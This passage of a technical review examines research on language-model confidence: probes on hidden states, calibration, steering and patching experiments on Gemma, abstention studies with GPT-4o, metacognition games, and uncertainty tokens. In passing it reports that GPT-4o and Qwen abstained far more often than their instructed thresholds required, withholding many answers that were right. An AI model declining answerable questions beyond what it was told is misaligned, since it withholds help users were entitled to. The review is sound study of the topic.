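The embedding classifier did slightly better on trivia but transferred much worse. This is good evidence that the direction captures more than the topics on which a model tends to fail. There were some exceptions to these averages. On simple sums, the stated confidence of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the direction. On medals, the embedding classifier did better than the direction for Qwen.

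All three methods failed on GSM8k. The difficulty seems to be with multi-step problems, because the trivia direction predicted correctness well on simple sums. That result counts against Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' suggestion that factual and arithmetic correctness may have separate directions. A direction trained on GSM8k itself worked reasonably well there, so the hidden states did contain relevant information that the trivia direction missed.

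The method needed only about 160 questions to find a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000. But directions from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, which suggests that each partly captured cues specific to its dataset. Trivia probably transferred best because its questions are so varied.

Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, and these questions had the lowest scores. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction measures confidence. But they counted these replies as wrong answers when calculating AUROC, so part of the direction's success may come from predicting refusals, which by Kazei's argument should be the easier task.

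### Training on a later probe's estimates

A probe usually does better once the answer exists, but then someone has to pay for generating it. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, tries to get some of that improvement in advance. The method first trains a teacher, an ordinary correctness probe on the hidden state $h_{\text{post}}$ after the finished answer. It then trains a student to predict the teacher's output $t$ from the hidden state $h_{\text{pre}}$ before the answer, by minimising

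$$\sum_i \left(D(h_{\text{pre},i}) - t_i\right)^2$$

In both cases the hidden state comes from the end of a prompt that asks the model how confident it is. Once trained, the student $D$ needs only the question. Estimating confidence after the answer uses 2.2 to 2.5 times the computational resources.

The student can't learn anything about the answer that $h_{\text{pre}}$ doesn't contain. If the teacher is calibrated and the later state includes everything relevant in the earlier one, then

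$$\mathbb{E}[t \mid h_{\text{pre}}] = P(\text{right} \mid h_{\text{pre}})$$

which is exactly what a probe trained directly on right and wrong marks would learn from unlimited data. The advantage is that the teacher's targets are less noisy. A doubtful answer might have a target of 0.6, where its mark would have to be 0 or 1.

Kale tested five open models with up to 32 billion parameters on nine datasets. The calibration figures below come from a smaller run than the AUROC figures.

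| Questions | AUROC: direct probe / student / teacher | ECE: direct probe / student / teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 / 0.731 / 0.756 | 0.156 / 0.121 / 0.104 |
| Logic | 0.628 / 0.696 / 0.722 | 0.231 / 0.183 / 0.153 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 / 0.652 / 0.668 | 0.275 / 0.250 / 0.224 |

By these averages, the student recovers about two thirds of the calibration gain on factual questions, a little less on logic, and half on mathematics. In Kale's larger run, the figure for factual questions is 55%.

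The absolute errors are still large. Kale kept the share of right answers between 35% and 65%, so a signal that always gave 50% would have an ECE of at most 0.15. The student does worse than that on logic and mathematics. It can still rank answers, but its probabilities need correcting before anyone relies on them. A direct probe with a corrected scale would also be a fairer comparison, since temperature scaling might remove much of the same error with almost no extra computation.

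Kale also reports that a student trained on 25 examples beats a direct probe trained on 25. But the student's teacher had learned from the full training set, so the student benefited indirectly from many more marked answers.

When Kale trained on some datasets and tested on another of the same type, the student's average ECE was about 0.27 with 500 examples, compared with 0.31 for the direct probe. With 25 examples, the student was slightly worse than the direct probe for two of the five models. Transfer between types, such as from factual recall to mathematics, failed for both predictors. Their ECEs were between 0.55 and 0.63, and neither was consistently better. This fits the trivia direction's failure on GSM8k.

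### Good ranking and poor calibration

Two probes can rank answers equally well and still differ greatly in calibration. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found this in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events. A typical prompt contains a question, such as where a court hearing will take place, and summaries of up to five news articles. The model reasons in writing, then gives an answer and the probability that the answer is right.

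Their probes combine the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_N$ of many tokens before the final weighted sum. They compared three ways of doing this:

$$\phi_{\text{mean}} = \frac1N\sum_i h_i, \qquad \phi_{\text{attn}} = \sum_i a_i h_i, \qquad \phi_{\text{cov}} = \frac1N\sum_i (L^\top h_i)(R^\top h_i)^\top$$

The first is a plain average, and the second uses trained weights $a_i$ to emphasise some tokens. The third, a covariance probe, uses trained matrices $L$ and $R$ to compress each hidden state in two ways. It then records which of the resulting features tend to be large together.

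Probes applied at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. The covariance probe that Sarfati and colleagues finally chose covered almost the whole reasoning and ranked answers no better than the model's stated probability, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758. But the probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 against 0.093. Answers with a stated probability of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those with a stated probability of 75% were right 44% of the time.

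Attention probes ranked answers about as well as covariance probes but stayed overconfident. Both kinds were trained to minimise the same log loss, which doesn't guarantee calibration on new questions. In a separate test on competition mathematics, with a model trained to state calibrated confidence, a probe had a better AUROC (0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative) but a slightly worse ECE (0.143 against 0.125).

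The early signal is strong partly because reasoning changes these forecasts little. When Sarfati and colleagues made a larger version of the model answer immediately, it gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions, and its stated confidence was nearly the same as after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

The 8B model was also right far more often when the articles mentioned the correct answer (86 to 94% of the time) than when they didn't (26 to 33%). A probe at the end of the prompt could therefore do well just by detecting whether the articles contain a plausible answer. That would be a good reason for confidence, but another model could also detect it from the prompt.

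### Difficulty of the question or state of the model

The hidden state at the end of a question is computed from the question alone, so every probe in this section so far might only have learned which questions are hard for everyone. This hardly matters for deciding whether to trust an answer, but it leaves open whether the network has a signal about itself.

Simple measures of difficulty explain some but not all of the results. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 mathematics competition problems with results from both school students and several models. Linear probes predicted the students' difficulty ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. They predicted the models' success rates less well, at 0.40 to 0.64, but still better than question length or a word-frequency classifier did.

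In a test with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with three reasoning settings, the hidden state became less informative as the model reasoned more. The table shows results on mathematics, with the most common answer among five samples taken as the model's answer.

| Reasoning setting | Accuracy | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, nonlinear probe | AUROC, word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
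| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

One would expect some decline, because a long solution depends more on steps the model hasn't yet taken. The nonlinear probe recovers some of the loss, which suggests that some of the information remains in a more complicated form, but its scores are too uneven to tell how much.

A harder test is to predict one model's success from another model's hidden states. If the other model's states work equally well, the probe doesn't need information that only the first model has. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran a version of this test by fine-tuning whole models. Llama3-70B learned to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, and was right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, predicting whether Llama3-70B would answer correctly, was right 78.2% of the time.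 Xiao and colleagues conclude that a model has little or no special knowledge of its own correctness.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide a signal found only in a model's own states. Models of similar size are both right or both wrong on about 75 to 80% of questions, so a signal that predicts whether Gemma will succeed also predicts Llama's success fairly well. They trained linear probes on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and, like Xiao and colleagues, found no general advantage for a model's own states on full test sets. When they kept only the questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't, a model's own states predicted its success on factual questions better than the other model's states did, by about 5%, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On mathematics, they still found no advantage.

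The size of the factual advantage is hard to interpret. Suppose Gemma's hidden states contain a signal that Gemma will succeed. A probe trained on those states to predict Llama's success learns to rely on this signal because it helps on most questions, but the signal misleads the probe on questions where the two models disagree. The gap therefore combines the information that Llama's states add with the errors that Gemma's signal causes. Either effect requires hidden states to carry information specific to their own model, so the basic conclusion holds.

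It also agrees with the earlier comparison of P(IK) heads, where each head scored its own model's successes a few percentage points higher. For looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states add about 0.05 AUROC to a baseline that includes features of the question. Across these studies, most of what a probe predicts seems to be how difficult a question is for models in general. On factual questions, a smaller part seems to be specific to the model, which makes sense if that part reflects which facts the model has stored.

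### Predicting the outcome partway through

A hidden state at the end of the question is also the same for every attempt, so we can't use it to distinguish a good solution from a bad one to the same problem. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, looked at hidden states during the reasoning, after the model had written some of the text but before it gave the final answer.

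They used Llama-3.2 3B Instruct and estimated the outcome distribution $o_t$ at each token by the Forking Paths method, which samples many continuations from each likely next token. They then trained a linear probe to predict the whole distribution from the hidden state at that token. Its loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated distribution and the probe's prediction $q_t$:

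$$D(o_t \,\|\, q_t) = \sum_a o_t(a)\,\ln\frac{o_t(a)}{q_t(a)}$$

This is zero for a perfect prediction. To control for difficulty and for clues in the text, they gave the same text to another model, Gemma-2 2B, and trained a second probe to predict Llama's outcomes from Gemma's hidden states.

On ten multiple-choice algebra problems, the Llama probe had a loss of 0.11 at layer 8 and the Gemma probe 0.19. Always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85, and giving every answer the same probability gave 1.53. If two answers were equally likely, predicting 72% and 28% would give a loss of 0.11, and predicting 78% and 22% would give 0.19. Most of the information is therefore available to another model that processes the same text, but Llama's own states allow better predictions. The gap widened in later layers because the Gemma probe got worse while the Llama probe stayed accurate.

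Both losses may be lower than they would be on new responses, because the test tokens came from the same responses as the training tokens. The outcome distribution can stay almost constant for long stretches, so a probe can succeed by detecting that a token is close to a training token. The comparison with Gemma controls for part of this, but Gemma is also the smaller model and may follow the algebra less well. Predicting Gemma's outcomes from both models' states would help separate these explanations.

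Zur and colleagues also tested whether intervening on the hidden states could change the model's answer. For a chosen answer $A$, they collected 500 responses that ended in $A$ and 500 that didn't, and took the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, as in the trivia study. They then sampled ten continuations from a given token, adding this difference vector to the hidden state at that token and at every token the model wrote afterwards. They measured steering success as the share of continuations that ended in $A$ minus the probability of $A$ without steering.

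In one problem, the model had to find the percentage profit or loss on a book sold for 25.75, given that selling it for 27.50 would make a 10% profit. The correct answer is a 3% profit. The model correctly calculated the cost price as 25.00, but at token 114 it wrote the word "loss", and the likely outcome switched from a 3% profit to a 3% loss. Steering towards the correct answer was fairly successful up to that token but almost useless afterwards.

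Across the tokens of this response, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the unsteered probability of the correct answer, both on logarithmic scales. The average correlation over four responses was 0.64. Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while the model is uncertain. The correlation supports this only indirectly, because a high probability for one answer isn't uncertainty. If the correct answer already had a probability of 95%, steering could add at most 5 percentage points. The steering vector also came from tokens near the end of the responses, where the text probably already contained the answer, so it may push the model towards writing that answer without affecting any signal of confidence. All four responses came from problems that Zur and colleagues picked because the model was unsure of the answer.

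## How transformers store confidence and whether they use it

Probes can't show whether a network uses the confidence information they find, so researchers also change the hidden state while the network runs and see whether the output changes. Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind and several colleagues published a series of such experiments in 2026. Most of the interventions are on Gemma 3 27B, an open 62-layer model from the same company.

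### Where a confidence rating comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) showed the model trivia questions together with answers it had given earlier. Each prompt had a line break after the answer, then instructions to pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended with "Confidence:". Each class began with a different token, so the model's next token was enough to identify its rating.

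The model could work out the rating at the final colon, after reading the instructions, or it could assess the answer as soon as the answer ends, store the result and retrieve it later. A position in a transformer can't draw on later positions, so the hidden state at the line break before the instructions can't depend on them. If that state carries a confidence signal that affects the rating, the model formed the signal before it read the request for a rating.

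The first test was steering. Kumaran and colleagues averaged the hidden states from 25 trials rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance", and took the difference, $v$. They used only trials with correct answers, so $v$ should reflect the rating more than whether the answer was right. They scaled $v$ to 3% of the size of a typical hidden state and added a multiple of it while the model ran:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v, \qquad \alpha = \pm 2 \text{ or } \pm 5$$

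Steering with positive values raised the ratings, and negative values lowered them. Steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon. It had no effect at the control position, the token just after the line break.

Patching tests whether a stored state is enough to restore a rating. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's token embeddings with averages from other trials, which removed the answer's content and pushed the ratings down to the lowest class. They then ran the model on the damaged input again but restored a single hidden state, at one layer and one position, from the undamaged run. The measure is the share of the lost confidence that comes back:

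$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{damaged}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{damaged}}}$$

Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the confidence, and restoring the control token recovered none. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, which is expected because that position produces the rating.

Noising tests whether the model depends on a hidden state by replacing that state with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, while leaving the answer intact. Noising the state at the line break or at the final colon partly disrupted the confidence ratings.

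The line break might still carry the content of the answer instead of an assessment of it. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues transplanted hidden states between trials. Inserting a state from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one lowered the confidence rating, even though the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised ratings. Swaps between trials with similar confidence had no such systematic effect.

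They traced the signal's route by blocking attention between particular positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Preventing the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, with the largest effect in layers 22 to 28. Preventing the final colon from attending to the line break changed about 21%, mostly in layers 30 to 36. Preventing the colon from attending directly to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. The signal seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

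The line break is not the only place where the model stores its confidence. The full instructions put more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon. With that prompt, blocking the direct link between the two had no effect, and even stopping every later token from reading the line break changed only 20% of ratings. Kumaran and colleagues regard the line break as the main route but not the only one. Tokens inside the instructions can also read the answer, so part of the assessment may happen there, after the request for a rating. The prompt also begins by presenting an answer that the model gave earlier, which may itself trigger an assessment. These interventions don't test whether the same signal appears when a model simply answers a question in conversation.

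Qwen 2.5 7B, with 28 layers, showed the same pattern. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters and 40 layers, patching the line break restored confidence. Noising it had no effect, apparently because the written reasoning holds the same information in many places.

The stored signal contains much more than token probability. Six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities, including the average and the minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings. Adding the hidden state at the line break, at layer 40, explained a further 38%:

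$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{log-probabilities}} = 0.38$$

This figure may be an underestimate, since another probe in the same paper, apparently trained with a different penalty on its weights, explained about 75% of the variance at that position.

Kumaran and colleagues call the signal a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. It is richer in that token probabilities don't account for it, but the resulting ratings were no better at finding errors. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 for correctness, compared with 0.75 for the average token log-probability.

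### Answering or abstaining

A stored signal could affect a model's stated confidence without affecting anything else it does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, therefore let models decline to answer. They ran the experiment in four phases, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 1,000 factual questions with four answer choices each.

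In phase 1, the model had to answer, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right. Kumaran and colleagues recorded two confidence signals. Calibrated confidence is the token probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. Verbal confidence is the confidence class the model picked when shown its answer again in a separate run.

Phase 2 added a fifth option, abstaining, and advised the model to choose it if no answer was clearly correct. Kumaran and colleagues then predicted abstention from the phase 1 confidence $C$ and the difficulty of the question $D$:

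$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)$$

The probability of abstaining is 0.5 when the sum in brackets is zero. GPT-4o reached this point at a confidence of about 77%, which they call its implicit threshold. Abstention changed gradually around this threshold, with 10 more points of confidence reducing the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention far better than difficulty, the availability of relevant documents or ten features of the question's wording and topic.

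Phase 3 used steering, this time on Gemma, at the last token before the answer. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This large effect is hard to interpret because the steering vector came from trials that differed in the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The vector may therefore partly represent a preference for answering, in which case adding it would reduce abstention whether or not it also represented confidence.

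The same problem affects a follow-up analysis, which attributes 67% of the steering effect to confidence moving from the abstention option to the answers. The model picks the option with the highest probability, so this shift is nearly the same thing as the decision.

In phase 4, the instructions set a threshold $T$, from 0 to 100%, and told the model to abstain if its confidence was lower. GPT-4o abstained more as $T$ rose, and its phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions it would answer. The fitted point at which it abstained half the time was roughly

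$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

with both quantities in percent. At a confidence of 80%, $T_{50}$ is about 46%. A model that followed the instruction literally would have answered at any threshold below 80%, so GPT-4o was much more cautious than it was told to be. Gemma hardly abstained at all under the original wording. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold.

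### Following a signal that says little about correctness

A model can act on its confidence consistently and still gain little accuracy. Suppose it gets 30 of 50 high-confidence questions right and 20 of 50 low-confidence questions right. If it answers the first group and abstains on the second, confidence predicts its decisions perfectly. But the AUROC of confidence for correctness is only 0.60, and abstaining raises accuracy on the questions it answers only from 50% to 60%.

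Gemma's hidden states fit this description. At the last token before the phase 1 answer, linear probes at layer 37 explained 39% of the variance in verbal confidence and 58% in calibrated confidence. The best probe for correctness at the same position had an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as calibrated confidence itself (0.62). Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the hidden state held information about correctness, beyond the two confidence measures, that guided abstention. This additional information predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, about chance.

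In the trivia experiments, by contrast, the hidden state just before the answer held little information about verbal confidence, and changing it had no effect on the rating. The question format probably explains the difference. A multiple-choice prompt contains the candidate answers, so the model can assess them before it chooses, but in the trivia task it had nothing to assess until it had written an answer. Consistent with this, probes at the end of the multiple-choice question, before the options, predicted almost nothing.

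GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions in phase 2 and got 69.1% of the rest right, 5.4 percentage points more than when it answered everything. Its calibrated confidence separated right from wrong answers with a reported AUROC of 0.90. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers were normally distributed with equal spread, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence would have given an accuracy of about 94%, so GPT-4o can't have been following this signal closely. Calibrated confidence predicted abstention better than difficulty or any of the question features Kumaran and colleagues tested, but most of the variation in abstention remained unexplained.

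Verbal confidence accounts for some of the rest. It helped to predict abstention in all four models tested, beyond what calibrated confidence predicted, although it was worse at separating right from wrong answers. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined this more closely. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, then decided in a later step whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". For each signal, Kumaran calculated

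$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Across four models and two datasets, the median gap was 0.13 for verbal confidence classes and 0.02 for calibrated token probability.

A gap could arise simply because the model abstains whenever its verbal confidence falls below a cutoff, since its decisions would then follow verbal confidence closely even if that confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that calibrated token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness at close to chance level. This suggests that "90% sure" partly reflects how likely the model is to stand by its answer, which can be high even when the answer is wrong.

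### Detecting an error after answering

Kumaran's group interprets these results using a distinction from neuroscience between first-order and second-order signals. Here, token probabilities are the first-order signal, and a partly separate computation produces the second-order signal, as in the betting networks of 2007. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested what the second-order signal predicts that token probability does not.

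Because the model used greedy decoding, the paper treats first-order confidence as always highest for the chosen answer. It concludes that a purely first-order system can't detect its own errors, which is too strong. If "Sydney" has the highest probability, at 0.4, and the rest is spread over other cities, the probabilities alone imply that "Sydney" is probably wrong, but they can't favour another answer over it. A second-order signal can, just as a person who fails to recall a name may still recognise that the one they came up with is wrong.

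This account leads to three predictions. Verbal confidence should be a better predictor than token probability of whether the model rejects its own answer. The hidden state at the line break after the answer should be a better predictor still, if the stated rating reflects only part of the model's evaluation. That hidden state should also help predict which errors the model can correct.

Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5% right. It then saw each answer again, judged whether that answer was correct, and gave a second one. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. These rates imply that about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong. The second attempt raised accuracy to 79.2%.

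The first two predictions held clearly. Token log-probability predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding verbal confidence raised this to 0.83. Among wrong answers alone, token log-probability was at chance (0.48) and verbal confidence reached 0.74. A layer-30 probe at the line break did better than any combination of these outputs, with an AUROC of 0.99 on all answers. For wrong answers alone, the paper gives 0.96 in one place and 0.89 in another. The probed hidden state comes before the request for a verdict, so the verdict was largely determined before Gemma was asked for it. But these figures measure how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, which missed two thirds of the errors.

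Evidence for the third prediction is weaker. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Neither verbal confidence (0.52) nor all the visible outputs combined (0.48) predicted which new answers were right, while the probe reached 0.61. The probe reached 0.81 to 0.86 when Gemma assessed wrong answers that the experimenters had supplied. That task may be easier than predicting whether Gemma will correct an answer it gave itself, because the probe can succeed by detecting whether Gemma can answer the question at all. The probe did better on Qwen 2.5 7B's own errors, reaching 0.77, compared with 0.57 for that model's visible outputs.

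Patching and noising led to different conclusions about whether the line break matters. Both were measured with $d'$, which compares how often the model accepts right and wrong answers after converting each rate to units of a normal distribution. A value of 0 means the model can't tell them apart. Damaging the answer tokens reduced $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the state at the line break at layer 30 brought it back to 0.89. But replacing the state at the line break with an average, while leaving the answer intact, made no difference. The last token of the answer seems to carry the same signal. When Kumaran and colleagues averaged out that token at layer 27, $d'$ was 0.82, and when they averaged out both, it fell to 0.31. The state at the line break is therefore largely sufficient for Gemma to detect an error, but not necessary.

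### Statistical decision confidence

These experiments use token probability as the first-order signal but don't test what it measures. It could reflect the strength of the evidence for an answer, or a preference that happens to correlate with being right. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical decision confidence, a theory developed in research on animals and humans, to distinguish these possibilities.

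Suppose an observer must say which of two patches has the higher contrast. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference, positive if the right patch is higher. The observer has access only to a noisy internal version of it:

$$d = \Delta + \varepsilon$$

The sign of $d$ determines the choice. Confidence is the probability that the choice is correct given $d$, and it increases with the size of $d$. In a language model, one can't observe $d$, so Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the difference between the logits of the two answers, $LD = \ell_A - \ell_B$, behaves like it. The theory requires four things:

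1. The model chooses A more often as the evidence for A increases.
2. $LD$ also increases with the evidence for A.
3. Among stimuli of equal strength, choices with a larger $|LD|$ are more often right.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, $|LD|$ rises on correct trials and falls on errors.

The last requirement is the most distinctive. If the evidence strongly favours the right patch, only unusually large noise can push $d$ to the wrong side, and it will rarely push it far beyond zero. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average size of $d$ is as follows:

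| Strength of evidence | Correct choices | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 0.37 |

When the two columns are plotted against the strength of the evidence, they diverge in a pattern known as the folded X. At zero strength there is no right answer, so the columns stand for the two choices.

A network without random sampling always gives the same logits for the same image. To get variation like $\varepsilon$, Kumaran and colleagues made many images with the same $\Delta$ but different irrelevant details, such as the exact pattern of noise in each patch. They tested three models that answer directly (Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B) and one reasoning model, Gemini Flash 3. The tasks involved contrast, circle size and shape roundness, though they did not test every model on all three.

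The logits met the requirements almost everywhere. On the contrast task, for example, Qwen's $|LD|$ rose with a slope of 8.08 on correct trials and fell with a slope of 1.11 on errors. The one exception was Gemma 3, whose $|LD|$ stayed flat on contrast errors. The pattern also held in a factual task where Qwen and Gemma 3 chose which of two cities has more people. Qwen got only 61.8% of these comparisons right, so the pattern doesn't depend on the model being good at the task.

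This is good evidence that answer logits behave like noisy evidence in simple two-way choices, but it doesn't show that the network computes a probability of being right. The sign of $LD$ determines the answer, so if $LD$ is the true evidence plus noise of roughly constant size, the folded X follows without the network evaluating its answer. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish a true probability from the raw strength of the evidence. A test that could would have to vary the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength.

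In a harder task, Qwen and Gemini answered questions about blurred scenes containing several objects. A larger $|LD|$ still predicted correct answers after accounting for the amount of blur, but $|LD|$ on wrong answers never fell as the images became clearer. Kumaran and colleagues say this result neither supports nor contradicts the theory, because blur removes information without favouring either answer. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means the theory makes firm predictions only when someone can specify the evidence in advance, which nobody can do for most questions people ask a language model.

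The prompt also told Qwen to withhold a contrast judgment if its chance of being correct was below 60%. Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 99.95% of those it kept were right, compared with 92.2% overall. Kumaran and colleagues describe the policy as near-optimal because Qwen mostly withheld the answers with the smallest $|LD|$. But 91.2% of the withheld answers were also right, so although Qwen ranked its answers well, its threshold was far too high for the 60% rule.

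### Ackerman's two games

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (ICLR 2026), Ackerman (2025) reached a more cautious conclusion from behaviour alone. Ackerman distrusts what models say about themselves because their training text is full of introspective writing they can imitate. Ackerman therefore designed two games in which a model does better if it can use information about its own state.

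In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, and tries to get as many right as possible between them. The prompt includes a record of the teammate's earlier answers. A model with access to its own confidence should pass its teammate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman measured this with a partial correlation between the model's decision and whether it had answered the same question correctly in an earlier test. The partial correlation controls for other variables, including topic, human difficulty ratings, question length and, for some models, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

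Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest value was 0.3. Many models had significant correlations on some sets, but few had them on all four, and newer models generally did better. The models often relied more on surface signs of difficulty than on anything specific to themselves. The values are low partly because of the measure, since a model can use its confidence well and still score low if that confidence predicts correctness poorly. When Ackerman replaced correctness with the entropy of the model's earlier answer probabilities, the highest value was nearly 0.5.

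The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test, is told that its previous answer was wrong, and has to answer again. If it can tell what it would have said, it should choose something else. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers in this version and in a neutral one, where they were told that the previous answer had been lost in transmission. Some recent models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but the effect was modest. Some of these models seemed to use strategies that don't require self-knowledge, although none of the alternative explanations Ackerman tested accounted for the GPT models' results.

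The two lines of work largely agree about correctness. Kumaran's group found an AUROC of 0.59 in Gemma's hidden states and a small gain in accuracy from GPT-4o's abstentions, both consistent with the other line's maximum partial correlation of 0.3. Both lines also found that a model's token probabilities predict its behavior better than the correctness of its answers does. "Structured metacognitive control" and "limited metacognition" to some extent describe the same modest effect.

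The two studies differ on how much models rely on surface cues. Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence had about ten times as much effect on whether GPT-4o abstained as difficulty or the wording of the question, whereas Ackerman found that models often favour such cues when deciding whether to delegate to a teammate. Both tested GPT-4o on multiple-choice versions of the same factual dataset, SimpleQA, so neither the model nor the questions can fully explain the difference. The tasks may explain some of it. A model deciding whether to delegate has to estimate its teammate's ability as well as its own, and some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. The prompt for the abstention task, by contrast, included the phrase "better to be safe than sorry".

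The controls also differ. Kumaran and colleagues measured difficulty by GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs and did not control for how widely known each answer is. A model may be more confident about famous subjects than obscure ones, so its confidence could partly reflect how well known the subject is. Adding Ackerman's controls to the analysis of the abstention data would test this. As with the probes, one could also check whether a different model's confidence predicts GPT-4o's abstentions equally well.

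## Special tokens that mark uncertainty

A language model can also pass a confidence signal to itself by writing a token that marks doubt. The token stays in the context, where every later position can attend to it without extra layers or a second run. In the entropy-guided loop, an outside program wrote the uncertainty report, but here the model writes the token itself. The difficulty is in training, because ordinary text contains no such token and researchers have to decide where it belongs.

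### An "I don't know" token

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, derived their labels from ordinary text. They added an "I don't know" token to a model's vocabulary and continued its pretraining with a modified target. If the model's most probable next token differs from the one in the text, part of the target moves to the new token. With $p_{\text{true}}$ for the probability of the token in the text and $p_{\max}$ for the highest probability of any token, the share that moves is

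$$\lambda = \tfrac12\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{true}}}{p_{\max}}\right)$$

Suppose the next word in the text is "Canberra", and the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to "Canberra" and 0.6 to "Sydney". Then $\lambda$ is 0.25, and the target becomes 75% "Canberra" and 25% "I don't know". If the model's top choice is right, $\lambda$ is zero and an extra penalty lowers the probability of "I don't know".

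Cohen and colleagues call $\lambda$ an uncertainty factor, but it is closer to a measure of how wrong the model's prediction was. If the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.4 and the correct answer, Canberra, 0.3, $\lambda$ is only 0.125. With Sydney at 0.9 and Canberra at 0.05, it is 0.47. So the model learns to give the token more probability where its top choice tends to be badly wrong, which is arguably more useful than marking cases where the top answers have similar probabilities.

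They trained Mistral-7B on about a billion tokens this way and tested it on five sets of factual sentences to complete. Precision is the share of attempted answers that are right, and recall is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. These are averages over the five sets:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Cut-off on the first token's probability | 68.0% | 39.7% |
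| Grouping several samples by meaning | 73.1% | 44.3% |
| "I don't know" token | 76.4% | 44.6% |

The token did slightly better than grouping samples and needs only one run. However, while recall stayed at 52.0% on TriviaQA, it fell from 35.5% to 20.5% on PopQA, another set of factual questions.

The training also applies to words that are hard to predict for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as a choice between two good wordings. Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting it to names and similar tokens. When they tested the model on summaries, they ignored the "I don't know" token because it was likely to appear in longer text. The token worked as a way to decline short answers, but they did not test it as a signal for later steps. Training also failed on the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters. The new token's initial probability was so small that it rounded to zero,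 which made the loss enormous.

### Confidence tokens for routing

Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, used the model's own mistakes as labels. The model first answers a set of training questions. A program then adds a "confident" token after each right answer and an "unconfident" token after each wrong one, and fine-tuning teaches the model to write them. Training skips the words of the wrong answers, so that the model learns to label these answers without learning to give them. The confidence score is

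$$c = \frac{P(\text{confident})}{P(\text{confident}) + P(\text{unconfident})}$$

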